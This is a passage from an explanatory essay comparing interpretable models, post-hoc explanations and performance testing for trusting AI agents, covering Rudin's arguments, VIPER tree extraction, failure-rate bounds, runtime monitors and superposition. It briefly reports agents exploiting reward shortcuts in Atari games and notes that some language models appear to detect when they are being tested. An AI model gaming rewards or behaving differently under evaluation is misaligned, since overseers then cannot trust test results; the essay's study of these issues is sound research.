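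Networks often reach the same answers as people but in different ways. Sharkey and colleagues cite image networks that recognise elephants more by skin texture than by shape, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a pattern into waves. Researchers understood this method only after the network had learned it. An examiner's knowledge of people would therefore be a poor guide to how such systems behave in a new situation.

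People also have a track record and can be held accountable. A surgeon has the same brain from one year to the next, and a careless one can lose their licence. A network can build a record too, perhaps faster than any surgeon, since many copies can work at once. But if its developer replaces the weights, which can happen overnight, the record belongs to a different network. Courts can hold the developer responsible, which encourages care but doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do. The more serious difference is that a network doesn't share our make-up, because even a long record can establish trust only in situations like those it covers.

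Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can readily observe and alter a network's internal states, which they cannot do with a brain. A hospital has to rely on a surgeon's training and record because it cannot inspect the surgeon's neurons. With a network, the hospital could ask for evidence about its internal states as well as its training and record.

### What would defeat the position

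Requiring people to understand an agent before relying on it is of little practical use if nobody can do so in time. Amodei described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI. He said Anthropic aimed to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and separately bet that interpretability would work like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. His evidence included an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several others found it, some using interpretability tools. Amodei has a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to sell AI to industries that need explanations. With 2027 about to begin, Barez and colleagues report that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to apply to the largest models.

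They also call the assumption that understanding makes systems safer "largely untested". To test it directly, researchers could give two groups the same agent, let only one group study its internals, and ask both to predict where it will fail. If the group with internal access did no better across many agents, that would be strong evidence against the claim that understanding helps people predict behaviour.

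Understanding an agent could even make matters worse by creating false confidence. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers explained the way small networks learn certain algebraic operations. A second team found that explanation incomplete, and a third found both accounts incomplete. Recording only part of a network can also mislead. When He and colleagues recorded only three units of four-unit networks, networks that differed greatly in how integrated they were produced identical data.

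Better training and testing could also remove much of the need to study an agent's internals. If agents trained in varied situations nearly always behaved well in new ones, it would matter less that different rules can fit the same rewards. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) proposes examining how agents succeed as well as whether they do, then using the results to improve the next round of training and testing. If this process caught nearly every dangerous rule, studying the agent's internals would add little to safety.

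Barez and colleagues ask whether anyone would still need to understand a system whose safety they could guarantee by other means. For instance, a drug pump with a mechanical limit on the dose prevents an overdose whatever the network controlling it has learned. But the limit would not ensure that the patient got enough of the drug, or explain the dose they received. The survey recommends letting developers release most AI services once the services meet well-defined practical standards, without waiting for complete understanding, but it makes an exception for special cases such as high-stakes uses.

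## The case for using models that people can read

Developers can avoid using an opaque network instead of trying to study one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for people to read directly. She opposes the common practice of using a black box and explaining its outputs afterwards.

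### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Many post-hoc explanations are simpler models that imitate the black box. Rudin points out that if such a model matched the black box on every input, people could use it instead. If they still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it on some inputs. An explanation that agrees with the black box on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are.

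For example, the braking network's plain-language rule gives the right answer in all six ordinary situations, so a carmaker could install the rule instead of the network's eleven numbers. The LIME formula for the same network is wrong whenever only one of its two inputs is on.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well but misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so a model can use race to imitate a score that doesn't depend on it. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions".

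Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that claim to cover a whole model. A narrower explanation can be exactly right. For example, a bank can check the statement "you would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt" by running its model again with the lower debt. Rudin objects to these counterfactual explanations for a separate reason, which is that the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for the applicant to make, and the bank rarely knows which change is easiest.

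### The price in accuracy

People accept black boxes largely because they expect them to be more accurate, but Rudin claims that there is often no significant difference when the data are structured, that is, when they come as a table whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She also notes that the DARPA chart that ranked deep networks as the most accurate and least understandable models plotted no data and had no scales on its axes.

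One of her examples predicts whether a person in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

This model has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out. If they used the three rules instead, they could see that the seriousness of the charge isn't included.

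A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list can take an extremely long time, but it took less than a minute here.

Rudin reports similar results for other tabular data. In a 2018 competition on credit data, the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation, but a readable model that she had worked on performed just as well and won a prize. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. Readable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy more than changing the method did. This evidence is encouraging, but much of it comes from projects that she chose and worked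 on.

Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. The Rashomon set is the set of all models whose accuracy on the data is close to the best achievable. When data is limited, this set may contain many quite different models, and she argues that a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. Having many rules with the same score is a danger when training picks one arbitrarily, but it is useful to someone who can read them. For instance, an engineer who could read all the braking rules with a perfect score would choose one that still works when the 60-metre sensor fails.

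The argument suggests that accurate, readable models are likely to exist, but doesn't guarantee it. Rudin accepts that they can take more computing and expert time to build, but thinks the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision outweighs the extra effort.

### What a readable model revealed about pneumonia

The pneumonia case that Lipton retold began in the mid-1990s with a project to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project's researchers rejected their most accurate model, a neural network. On one data set the network had an AUC of 0.86, while logistic regression, a simple weighted sum, had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly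 chosen survivor.

A separate program that learned readable rules had revealed the misleading link between asthma and low risk. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this extra treatment lowered their risk. Caruana (2017) added in a talk that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, pneumonia patients with asthma would have had a much higher risk than average.

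The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they could not tell what other patterns needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment, and the network would have sent them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

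Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible readable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one measurement changes the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a coloured map that does the same for a pair of measurements. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw it. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds, which raises a 10% risk to at least about 23%.

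The new model again linked asthma to lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that early treatment explains these links too. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the rule-learning program of the 1990s missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease. The researchers believe the old network had learned them as well, so their caution about the network seems to have been justified.

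Using the readable model did not reduce accuracy here. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees into an opaque model. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, its AUC was 0.783, almost the same as that of boosted trees.

Readability only helps people who can recognise a mistake. A reader who knew nothing about medicine might have concluded from the asthma curve that asthma protects against pneumonia. Even the researchers could not say whether a jump in risk at age 86 reflected how doctors treat the very old or was an artefact of the model. A readable model can also be too large to check term by term. The model for returning patients had more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers looked at the ones that mattered most for particular patients.

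### Turning a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer. It could serve as a readable policy, but good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. On cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, an existing method for learning trees reached only 104 of 200 points after 200,000 attempts. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead trained a network first and used it to teach a tree. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

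1. Let the current policy play several games. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Record the states it visits, and label each with the action that the network would choose there.
3. Add these to the states from earlier rounds, and draw a sample in which states where a mistake would be costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample.
5. Repeat, and keep the tree that performs best.

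The tree has to play because its mistakes take it into states that the network would rarely reach. If the tree learned only from the network's games, it would have few examples of how to recover.

The weight of a state s in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return from following the network and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a first and following the network afterwards. For the drinks-can robot with a low battery and γ at 0.9, recharging returns 1.71 and searching returns −1.7, so the weight is 3.41. A state in which the best and worst actions differ by only 0.1 would appear in the sample about a thirty-fourth as often. The tree can then spend its limited number of tests on the decisions that matter.

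In Atari Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (tests and answers) that matched the network's maximum score. An earlier method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes. The tree received a handful of numbers, such as the positions and speeds of the ball and its own paddle, rather than the screen image.

The main benefit was that a computer could prove things about the trees. Bastani and colleagues made a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and extracted a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in tests. They then wrote the tree and the ball's motion as linear inequalities, and had a program search for any permitted starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. To fix this, they added one test at the top of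 the tree, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not fail from that position, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it failed from others.

They could not prove the same for Atari Pong because they had no exact description of how the game behaves. For cart-pole, their proof covered only the first ten time steps and used an approximation of the physics.

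A computer can check a tree that people would struggle to understand. The Pong tree needs at most 16 tests to make any decision, but nobody could keep all 769 of its nodes in mind. A tree for controlling a simulated running animal had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that the rules behind a deep tree's decision are always available, but people cannot do the calculations themselves. Smaller trees may be possible, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

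### Programs, concepts and a shortcut in Pong

A policy can also be a short computer program. Some researchers automatically generate programs that imitate a trained network, but Bastani and colleagues note that in early work, networks outperformed such programs even on the simple cart-pole task.

A policy is easier to read if it tests things people have names for. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that decide in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, the second calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and the third is a decision tree, extracted with VIPER, that uses these relations to choose an action. On nine Atari games, these agents scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better.

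The tree for Pong chose its moves mainly from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The researchers then discovered that this worked because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the paddle's height and the ball's height have a correlation above 0.99. When they made the opponent invisible but left it playing, their agent's score fell to the level of random play.

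Ordinary deep agents failed in the same way. Their saliency maps had marked both paddles and the ball as important, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. Making the policy readable had not prevented the shortcut, but it let the researchers see it. They fixed it simply by removing the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent, which then played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

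In another game, Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The readable agent learned to punch monkeys, as deep agents do. The problem here was the reward, and the agent completed the level only after the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the young kangaroo.

### Rules that only describe a network

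In these examples the tree replaces the network and chooses the actions, so anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy in use. If researchers instead extract rules from a network's behaviour but leave the network in control, the rules are a post-hoc explanation and Rudin's objection applies.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such rules fit two agents that fetch shelves in a simulated warehouse. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of if-then rules that accounts for recorded examples, using terms that people supply. Under one rule, the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

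The "activation rate" measures how often the rules implied an action when the agent took it. If an agent loads a shelf 100 times and the rules imply loading 60 of those times, the rate is 60%. In the warehouse, the overall rate rose from about 8% early in training to a peak of almost 30%. The rules look sensible, but they leave most of the agents' actions unexplained. Even a high rate would be limited evidence, because a rule that implied loading in every state would score 100% for that action.

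The researchers then compared the same rules with records from larger warehouses and those with fewer requested shelves. The rates fell, particularly in the larger warehouses, although the rules for loading still fit fairly well. The rates changed less in a second game, in which two agents keep a third away from a target. A description that fits an agent in one setting may therefore fit less well in another, where someone deciding whether to trust the agent would most need it.

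Agreement with the network is also a poor guide to how well a replacement will perform. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simple models to copy deep agents. In a spacecraft-landing game, a decision tree chose the same action as one network in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. A logistic regression agreed in only 73% of states but earned almost twice the network's return. A few disagreements at critical moments can matter more than many harmless ones, which is the assumption behind VIPER's weighting.

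### Networks trained to be readable

Developers can also keep using neural networks but train ones whose parts are easier to read. Rudin describes an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might label a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. These comparisons determine the label, so they are not an explanation added later. The classifier was about as accurate as the ordinary network it was based on. But a network still computes the resemblance, so a person can see which parts it matched but may not know what made them similar.

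To make language models easier to read, researchers have mainly tried sparsity. In 2025 OpenAI trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with most of their weights set to zero. Each unit then has few connections, so researchers can trace small groups of units that carry out a task.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active units instead. Its language model has five layers, each with a block of 8,192 units. At each step, only the eight most active units in a block pass on a signal. This pushes units to specialise. For example, one responds to words about planning and another to words about loud noises.

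To measure readability, the researchers had another language model describe what activates a unit, then use the description to predict whether new text would activate it. Its predictions were correct 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Small groups of units could also account for individual predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. With all but 11 of these units switched off, it kept 95% of that probability.

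The main drawback is size, since the sparse model needed eight times as many of these units as the ordinary model to predict text equally well. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 requires a network about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same performance, and hope this makes larger readable models practical. They have tested it only on small models trained on children's stories. Readable units also don't make the whole network readable, because there are about 41,000 of them and each small group explains one prediction.

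### Images and language

The main objection to using readable models is that short rules cannot recognise a pedestrian in a camera image or write a computer program. Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tabular data, and she accepts that the choice of method makes a real difference with images and sound. The objection is weak for an agent that sets a drug dose from a patient's chart, because the chart already consists of named measurements.

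The case for readable models is weaker for an agent that uses a camera. VIPER's Pong tree and Delfosse's agents both depend on something else to find the objects. Delfosse and colleagues mostly used a nearly perfect list of objects taken from the game's memory. When they trained agents with 5% of objects missing and small errors in position, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. But those agents chose their actions with small networks, so the test does not show that decision trees would cope equally well.

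It still helps to combine a network that finds objects with readable rules that choose actions, because engineers can check the network against pictures labelled with the right answer, such as where a pedestrian is standing. However, the rules can only use the objects the network lists, and Delfosse and colleagues note that their lists do not capture the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The network can also learn shortcuts. Pomerleau could have written a readable rule for steering between the edges of the road, but a network that located the edges by the grass would still have failed at the bridge.

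Without a list of named objects, people may be able to follow a tree's tests but not understand them. Qian and colleagues had a network reduce each Ms. Pac-Man screen to 16 numbers, and the resulting trees scored about as well as two of the deep agents they copied. But the first test in one tree is whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, which a reader can follow without knowing what it means in the game.

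The objection still holds almost completely for language-model agents. None of these methods produces a short set of rules that can write software or operate a computer, and Korznikov and colleagues say that abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world are beyond models as small as theirs. Rudin's proposed law would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions only where a readable model performs equally well, so it would not forbid such agents. She also suggests a weaker law that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable alternatives are. A hospital or court could then see how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model.

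## The case for relying on tested performance

No interpretable model can yet do what a language-model agent does. But a hospital or company that wants to use such an agent can test how well it performs without knowing how it works internally. Some philosophers argue that test results are often a better reason to rely on a system than an explanation would be.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

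The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know most of the relevant causes, such as the loads and the strength of the materials. Doctors rarely know as much. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

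Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, which researchers hoped would protect them. They developed cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

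According to *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), London concluded that hospitals should judge machine-learning models by the same standards as other medical interventions, preferably through randomised controlled trials. These trials assign patients to treatment at random, so a difference in outcomes between the groups is good evidence of the treatment's effect. London would restrict each model to tasks on which it has passed such tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and would keep checking it in use.

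Choosing a less accurate model because people can read it also has a downside. If an opaque model finds 95% of cancers and a readable one finds 90%, choosing the readable one means missing 50 more cancers in every 1,000 patients who have the disease.

London also disputed the usual lesson of the pneumonia case. The network's predictions were right for patients who received the usual care, so London recommends testing a model on the decision it will inform. But readable rules exposed the problem. A trial that sent patients home on the network's advice might also have revealed it, but only after patients with asthma had died.

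### Other ways to reach the same ends

In a 2020 paper, the philosopher Maya Krishnan asked what people want interpretability for. *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022) lists three aims she discusses: justifying models, dealing with bias, and combining human judgement with a model's output. Krishnan argues that people can describe each aim without mentioning interpretability, and should pursue it by whatever means work. For example, an auditor can look for discrimination by giving a lender's model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A doctor can learn from past results which patients a model tends to misjudge.

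Krishnan also doubts that explaining how a network works would justify its outputs. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), a summary of Krishnan's paper, repeats her comparison with a person who is asked for the reasons behind an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

Beisbart and Räz think Krishnan reaches her conclusion too quickly, because interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes. Yoon and colleagues (2021) describe investigators who worked around a medical algorithm's opacity with large, detailed data sets and some creativity, but who would have found the work much easier if they could have seen the algorithm's reasoning. An audit also covers only the questions somebody thought to ask, and the pneumonia researchers found a problem with asthma without looking for one. Krishnan herself does not claim that her case for abandoning interpretability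 is decisive.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent has the same probability p of failing on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no disasters in 60 operations can rule out only risks above about 5%. The actual risk may be much lower, but 60 operations are too few to show that.

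*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

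The table gives their results for three kinds of failure. The times assume 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Failure | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
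| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 65 million (3 years) |

Reducing the tolerated failure rate by a factor of ten requires ten times as many miles. It takes even more driving to show that cars are somewhat safer than people, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. If people fail at a rate λ₀ and the cars at a lower rate λ, the distance needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

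n = λ·(2.49 / (λ₀ − λ))²

For a death rate only 5% lower than human drivers', the required distance is 215 billion miles. Fleets have since grown well beyond 100 cars, which reduces the number of years needed but not the number of miles.

Engineers had already encountered this problem with other software. The NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods would require impractical amounts of testing. To show that a system fails at most once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run one copy without failure for about 340,000 years. So testing is good at measuring common failures, but it cannot by itself show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

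### What the bound takes for granted

The 3/n bound applies to future use only if the test conditions match the conditions of use. In a discussion of the RAND figures on a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) pointed out in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* that the test cars would have to meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers. A buyer could learn little about how a car performs on icy streets from a million test miles on dry motorways.

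The braking network shows how a gap in the tests can matter. Suppose testers run it 30,000 times with working sensors and it never fails, so the bound is 1 failure in 10,000. In use, 1 situation in 1,000 combines a wet road, a car 20 metres ahead and a broken 60-metre sensor, and the network fails every time. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound. The calculation was correct, but it applied only to working sensors. If q is the share of situations that the tests left out,

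overall failure rate = (1 − q)·(rate in tested situations) + q·(rate in the others)

More tests with working sensors would tighten the bound on the first rate and provide no information about the other.

If the testers had drawn 30,000 situations at random from actual use, about 30 would have included the broken sensor, and they would have seen the failure. But if the combination occurred only once in 100,000 situations, a random sample of that size would miss it 74% of the time. The bound on the average failure rate would still be correct, because such a rare situation adds little to the average, but the network would fail to brake for every driver who met it. Grote similarly argues that a model's good overall performance may not establish that it is reliable for a particular patient.

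The bound also holds only if the system stays the same. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, warns that every software update, and every change in the cars' surroundings, may invalidate earlier experience. RAND's hypothetical fleet would drive about 420,000 miles a week. If testers had to restart the count after each weekly update, a week without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 710 per 100 million miles, roughly 650 times the human rate. This is a worst case, since a small update may leave most of the behaviour unchanged, but testers need some reason to believe that a given update has done so.

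Finally, a test counts only the failures that somebody notices. If a hospital recognises only one in four of the harmful doses an agent gives, and blames the patient's illness for the rest, 300 patients without a recorded failure give an upper bound of 4% on the failure rate, rather than 1%. Unreported human failures can distort a comparison in the other direction. Kalra and Paddock cite 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers but estimate the true total at 382, so a car that records every crash would look worse than it is compared with the reported figure. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, and that an average can hide a shift of risk from one group of people to another.

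### Tests, monitors and fallbacks

Defenders of tested performance usually rely on more than a count of successes. Grote describes the approach as putting guardrails around a model to make errors less likely without explaining how it works. Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, for example, would base trust on validation, robustness tests, a record of successes and failures in use, and expert knowledge. Grote finds these conditions promising but too vague, because they don't specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be.

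Staged release limits harm while evidence accumulates. Suppose a dosing agent treats 300 closely supervised patients without harming any, which gives a bound of 1% on the rate of harm. If the hospital then uses it for 3,000 patients, the evidence is still compatible with about 30 harmful doses, compared with about six if it expands to only 600 patients. Kalra and Paddock think it may be impossible to establish that self-driving cars are safe before the public starts using them, so they recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as results come in.

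Stress tests deliberately create situations that are rare in use. Engineers could disconnect the braking network's 60-metre sensor and run 300 trials on a wet road with a car 20 metres ahead. If that situation occurs in 1 in 1,000 ordinary trials, they would need about 300,000 of them to meet it 300 times by chance. Simulation can make the trials cheaper, provided the simulated road resembles the real one closely enough. Stress tests therefore require far less testing, but somebody still has to think of each situation to include.

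Monitoring an agent in use can help with situations that nobody anticipated. One kind of monitor tracks outcomes and raises an alarm when failures increase, but by then people may already have been hurt. Another kind compares each input with those in the tests and hands over control when the input looks unfamiliar. Such a monitor might have reacted to the unusual image at Pomerleau's bridge before the Humvee swerved, even if nobody knew that the network was following the grass. This kind of monitor would not help if a dangerous situation looked ordinary.

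A monitor also needs a fallback controller, a simpler system that can take over and, for instance, bring a car to a stop. If the agent fails on 1 trip in 1,000 and the fallback fails on 1 in 100, both fail together on 1 in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. Butler and Finelli identify independence as the key assumption behind using separately written programs to back each other up. Two controllers that depend on the same camera may both fail in fog, and the combined rate could then be close to 1 in 1,000. Some tasks also have no safe way to stop. For example, a patient may need the drug that a pump has stopped delivering.

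Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a stated property holds for every input in a defined range. Engineers might require the braking network to brake whenever the 30-metre sensor is on. The other two inputs allow four combinations, and checking them all reveals the failure on a wet road with the 60-metre sensor off. The engineers would not have to understand the eleven weights or suspect that a sensor might break. Larger networks have too many inputs to list, so a program has to reason about whole ranges of them, which becomes difficult as the network and the range grow.

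A proof also covers only the property and environment that someone has described exactly, which is why Bastani and colleagues had no proof for Atari Pong. Verification is therefore most useful for narrow requirements, such as a maximum dose. Nobody knows how to define "drives sensibly" precisely enough for a program to check it.

### Drugs change slowly and agents change fast

Grote's main objection to London is that results transfer less reliably for models than for drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, researchers often expect its results to hold outside the trial, although philosophers dispute how far this expectation is justified. A model that works well in one hospital may perform badly in another in the same city, for instance because the second hospital uses different cameras or labels its data differently. A pill's formula also stays the same from year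 to year, whereas a developer may update an agent every week. Some language models also appear to detect when they are being tested, which a drug cannot do.

This objection weakens the analogy with aspirin, but it doesn't refute London's main claim. London's rule limits a model to uses for which it has been tested, so a new hospital or a substantial update would call for a new test. To detect a failure that affects 1 patient in 100, each new test needs about 300 patients, which a large hospital could manage. To detect a fatal failure that affects 1 patient in 100,000, it needs about 300,000, and the developer will probably have changed the model before the hospital finishes. The objection is therefore most serious for rare catastrophes and frequently updated agents.

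There may also be solutions other than understanding the model. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation, and that training on larger and more varied data could help. In medicine, however, privacy rules and small data sets make such training difficult.

Understanding how an agent makes its decisions could add most to testing where failures are too rare to count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that when nobody has yet observed a failure, statisticians should combine the record with what they already know about the risk. After 300 trials without a failure, someone who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would estimate a risk of 1 in 302. Someone whose prior knowledge was worth as much as one failure in 10,000 earlier trials would estimate about 1 in 10,300. The estimates differ because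 of the prior knowledge, so that knowledge has to be sound. Understanding the agent could provide it, but a mistaken account of how the agent works would make the estimate falsely reassuring.

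## Are deep networks opaque by nature?

Whether people can get a sound account of how an agent works depends on what makes networks opaque. Researchers have proposed several causes, and some would be much easier to overcome than others.

### Size, interaction and unfamiliar concepts

The most obvious reason deep networks are hard to interpret is their size. Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, has about 1.3 million neurons (the units in its hidden layers). Someone who spent ten minutes on each neuron and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 110 years to look at them all. But size only makes the job long, and language models can shorten it because they can now write descriptions of neurons, with many copies working at once.

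Networks also store what they learn across many weights. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons, in six different layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, that make words starting with a vowel more likely after "an". Removing any one of them made almost no difference, but removing all six changed the probability of the model's most likely next word by 0.42 on average. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the most likely word changed from "essential" to "crucial". A researcher who removed the neurons one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

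Knowledge can be spread across many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

Nonlinear interaction is a harder problem because the effect of one part depends on the others. In the braking network, with another car 50 metres ahead, switching on the wet-road input makes the car brake. With the other car 20 metres ahead and a broken 60-metre sensor, switching on the same input stops it from braking. No single number can therefore describe the input's effect. Thirty on-off inputs form 435 pairs and more than a billion combinations, so a network in which most of the combinations mattered would have no short description. Experiments are needed to find out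 how many of them matter in a trained network.

A network may also use concepts that people have no words for. A reader commenting on the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics studying a part of a network that tracks entropy. The researcher would see examples that activate this part without recognising what they had in common. Vedaldi's imagined mammogram network, which relied on a tissue marker unknown to doctors, raises the same difficulty. This kind of opacity depends on what the person studying the network knows, and people can learn new concepts. It also makes it hard to show that a neuron is meaningless, since it may represent a concept nobody has recognised yet.

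### Superposition

In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, an article about the image network InceptionV1. They traced how the network assembled a car from wheels and windows, or a dog's head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. But some neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several seemingly unrelated things. One responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

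The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features: a cat, a car and a bridge. The network can give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

car = (−0.5, 0.87)

bridge = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the activity of the first neuron and the second number is the activity of the second. If several features are present, their directions add up. To read a feature back, a later layer multiplies the activity by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds the two products. For a picture of a cat this gives 1 for cat, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for bridge. The two values of −0.5 are interference, and the later layer can remove them by turning negative results into zero. That doesn't always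 work:

| Features present | Activity of the two neurons | Cat | Car | Bridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, each comes through at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. If each is present in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000, and the network can represent a third feature with almost no loss. If each is present in half of all pictures, two or more appear together half the time.

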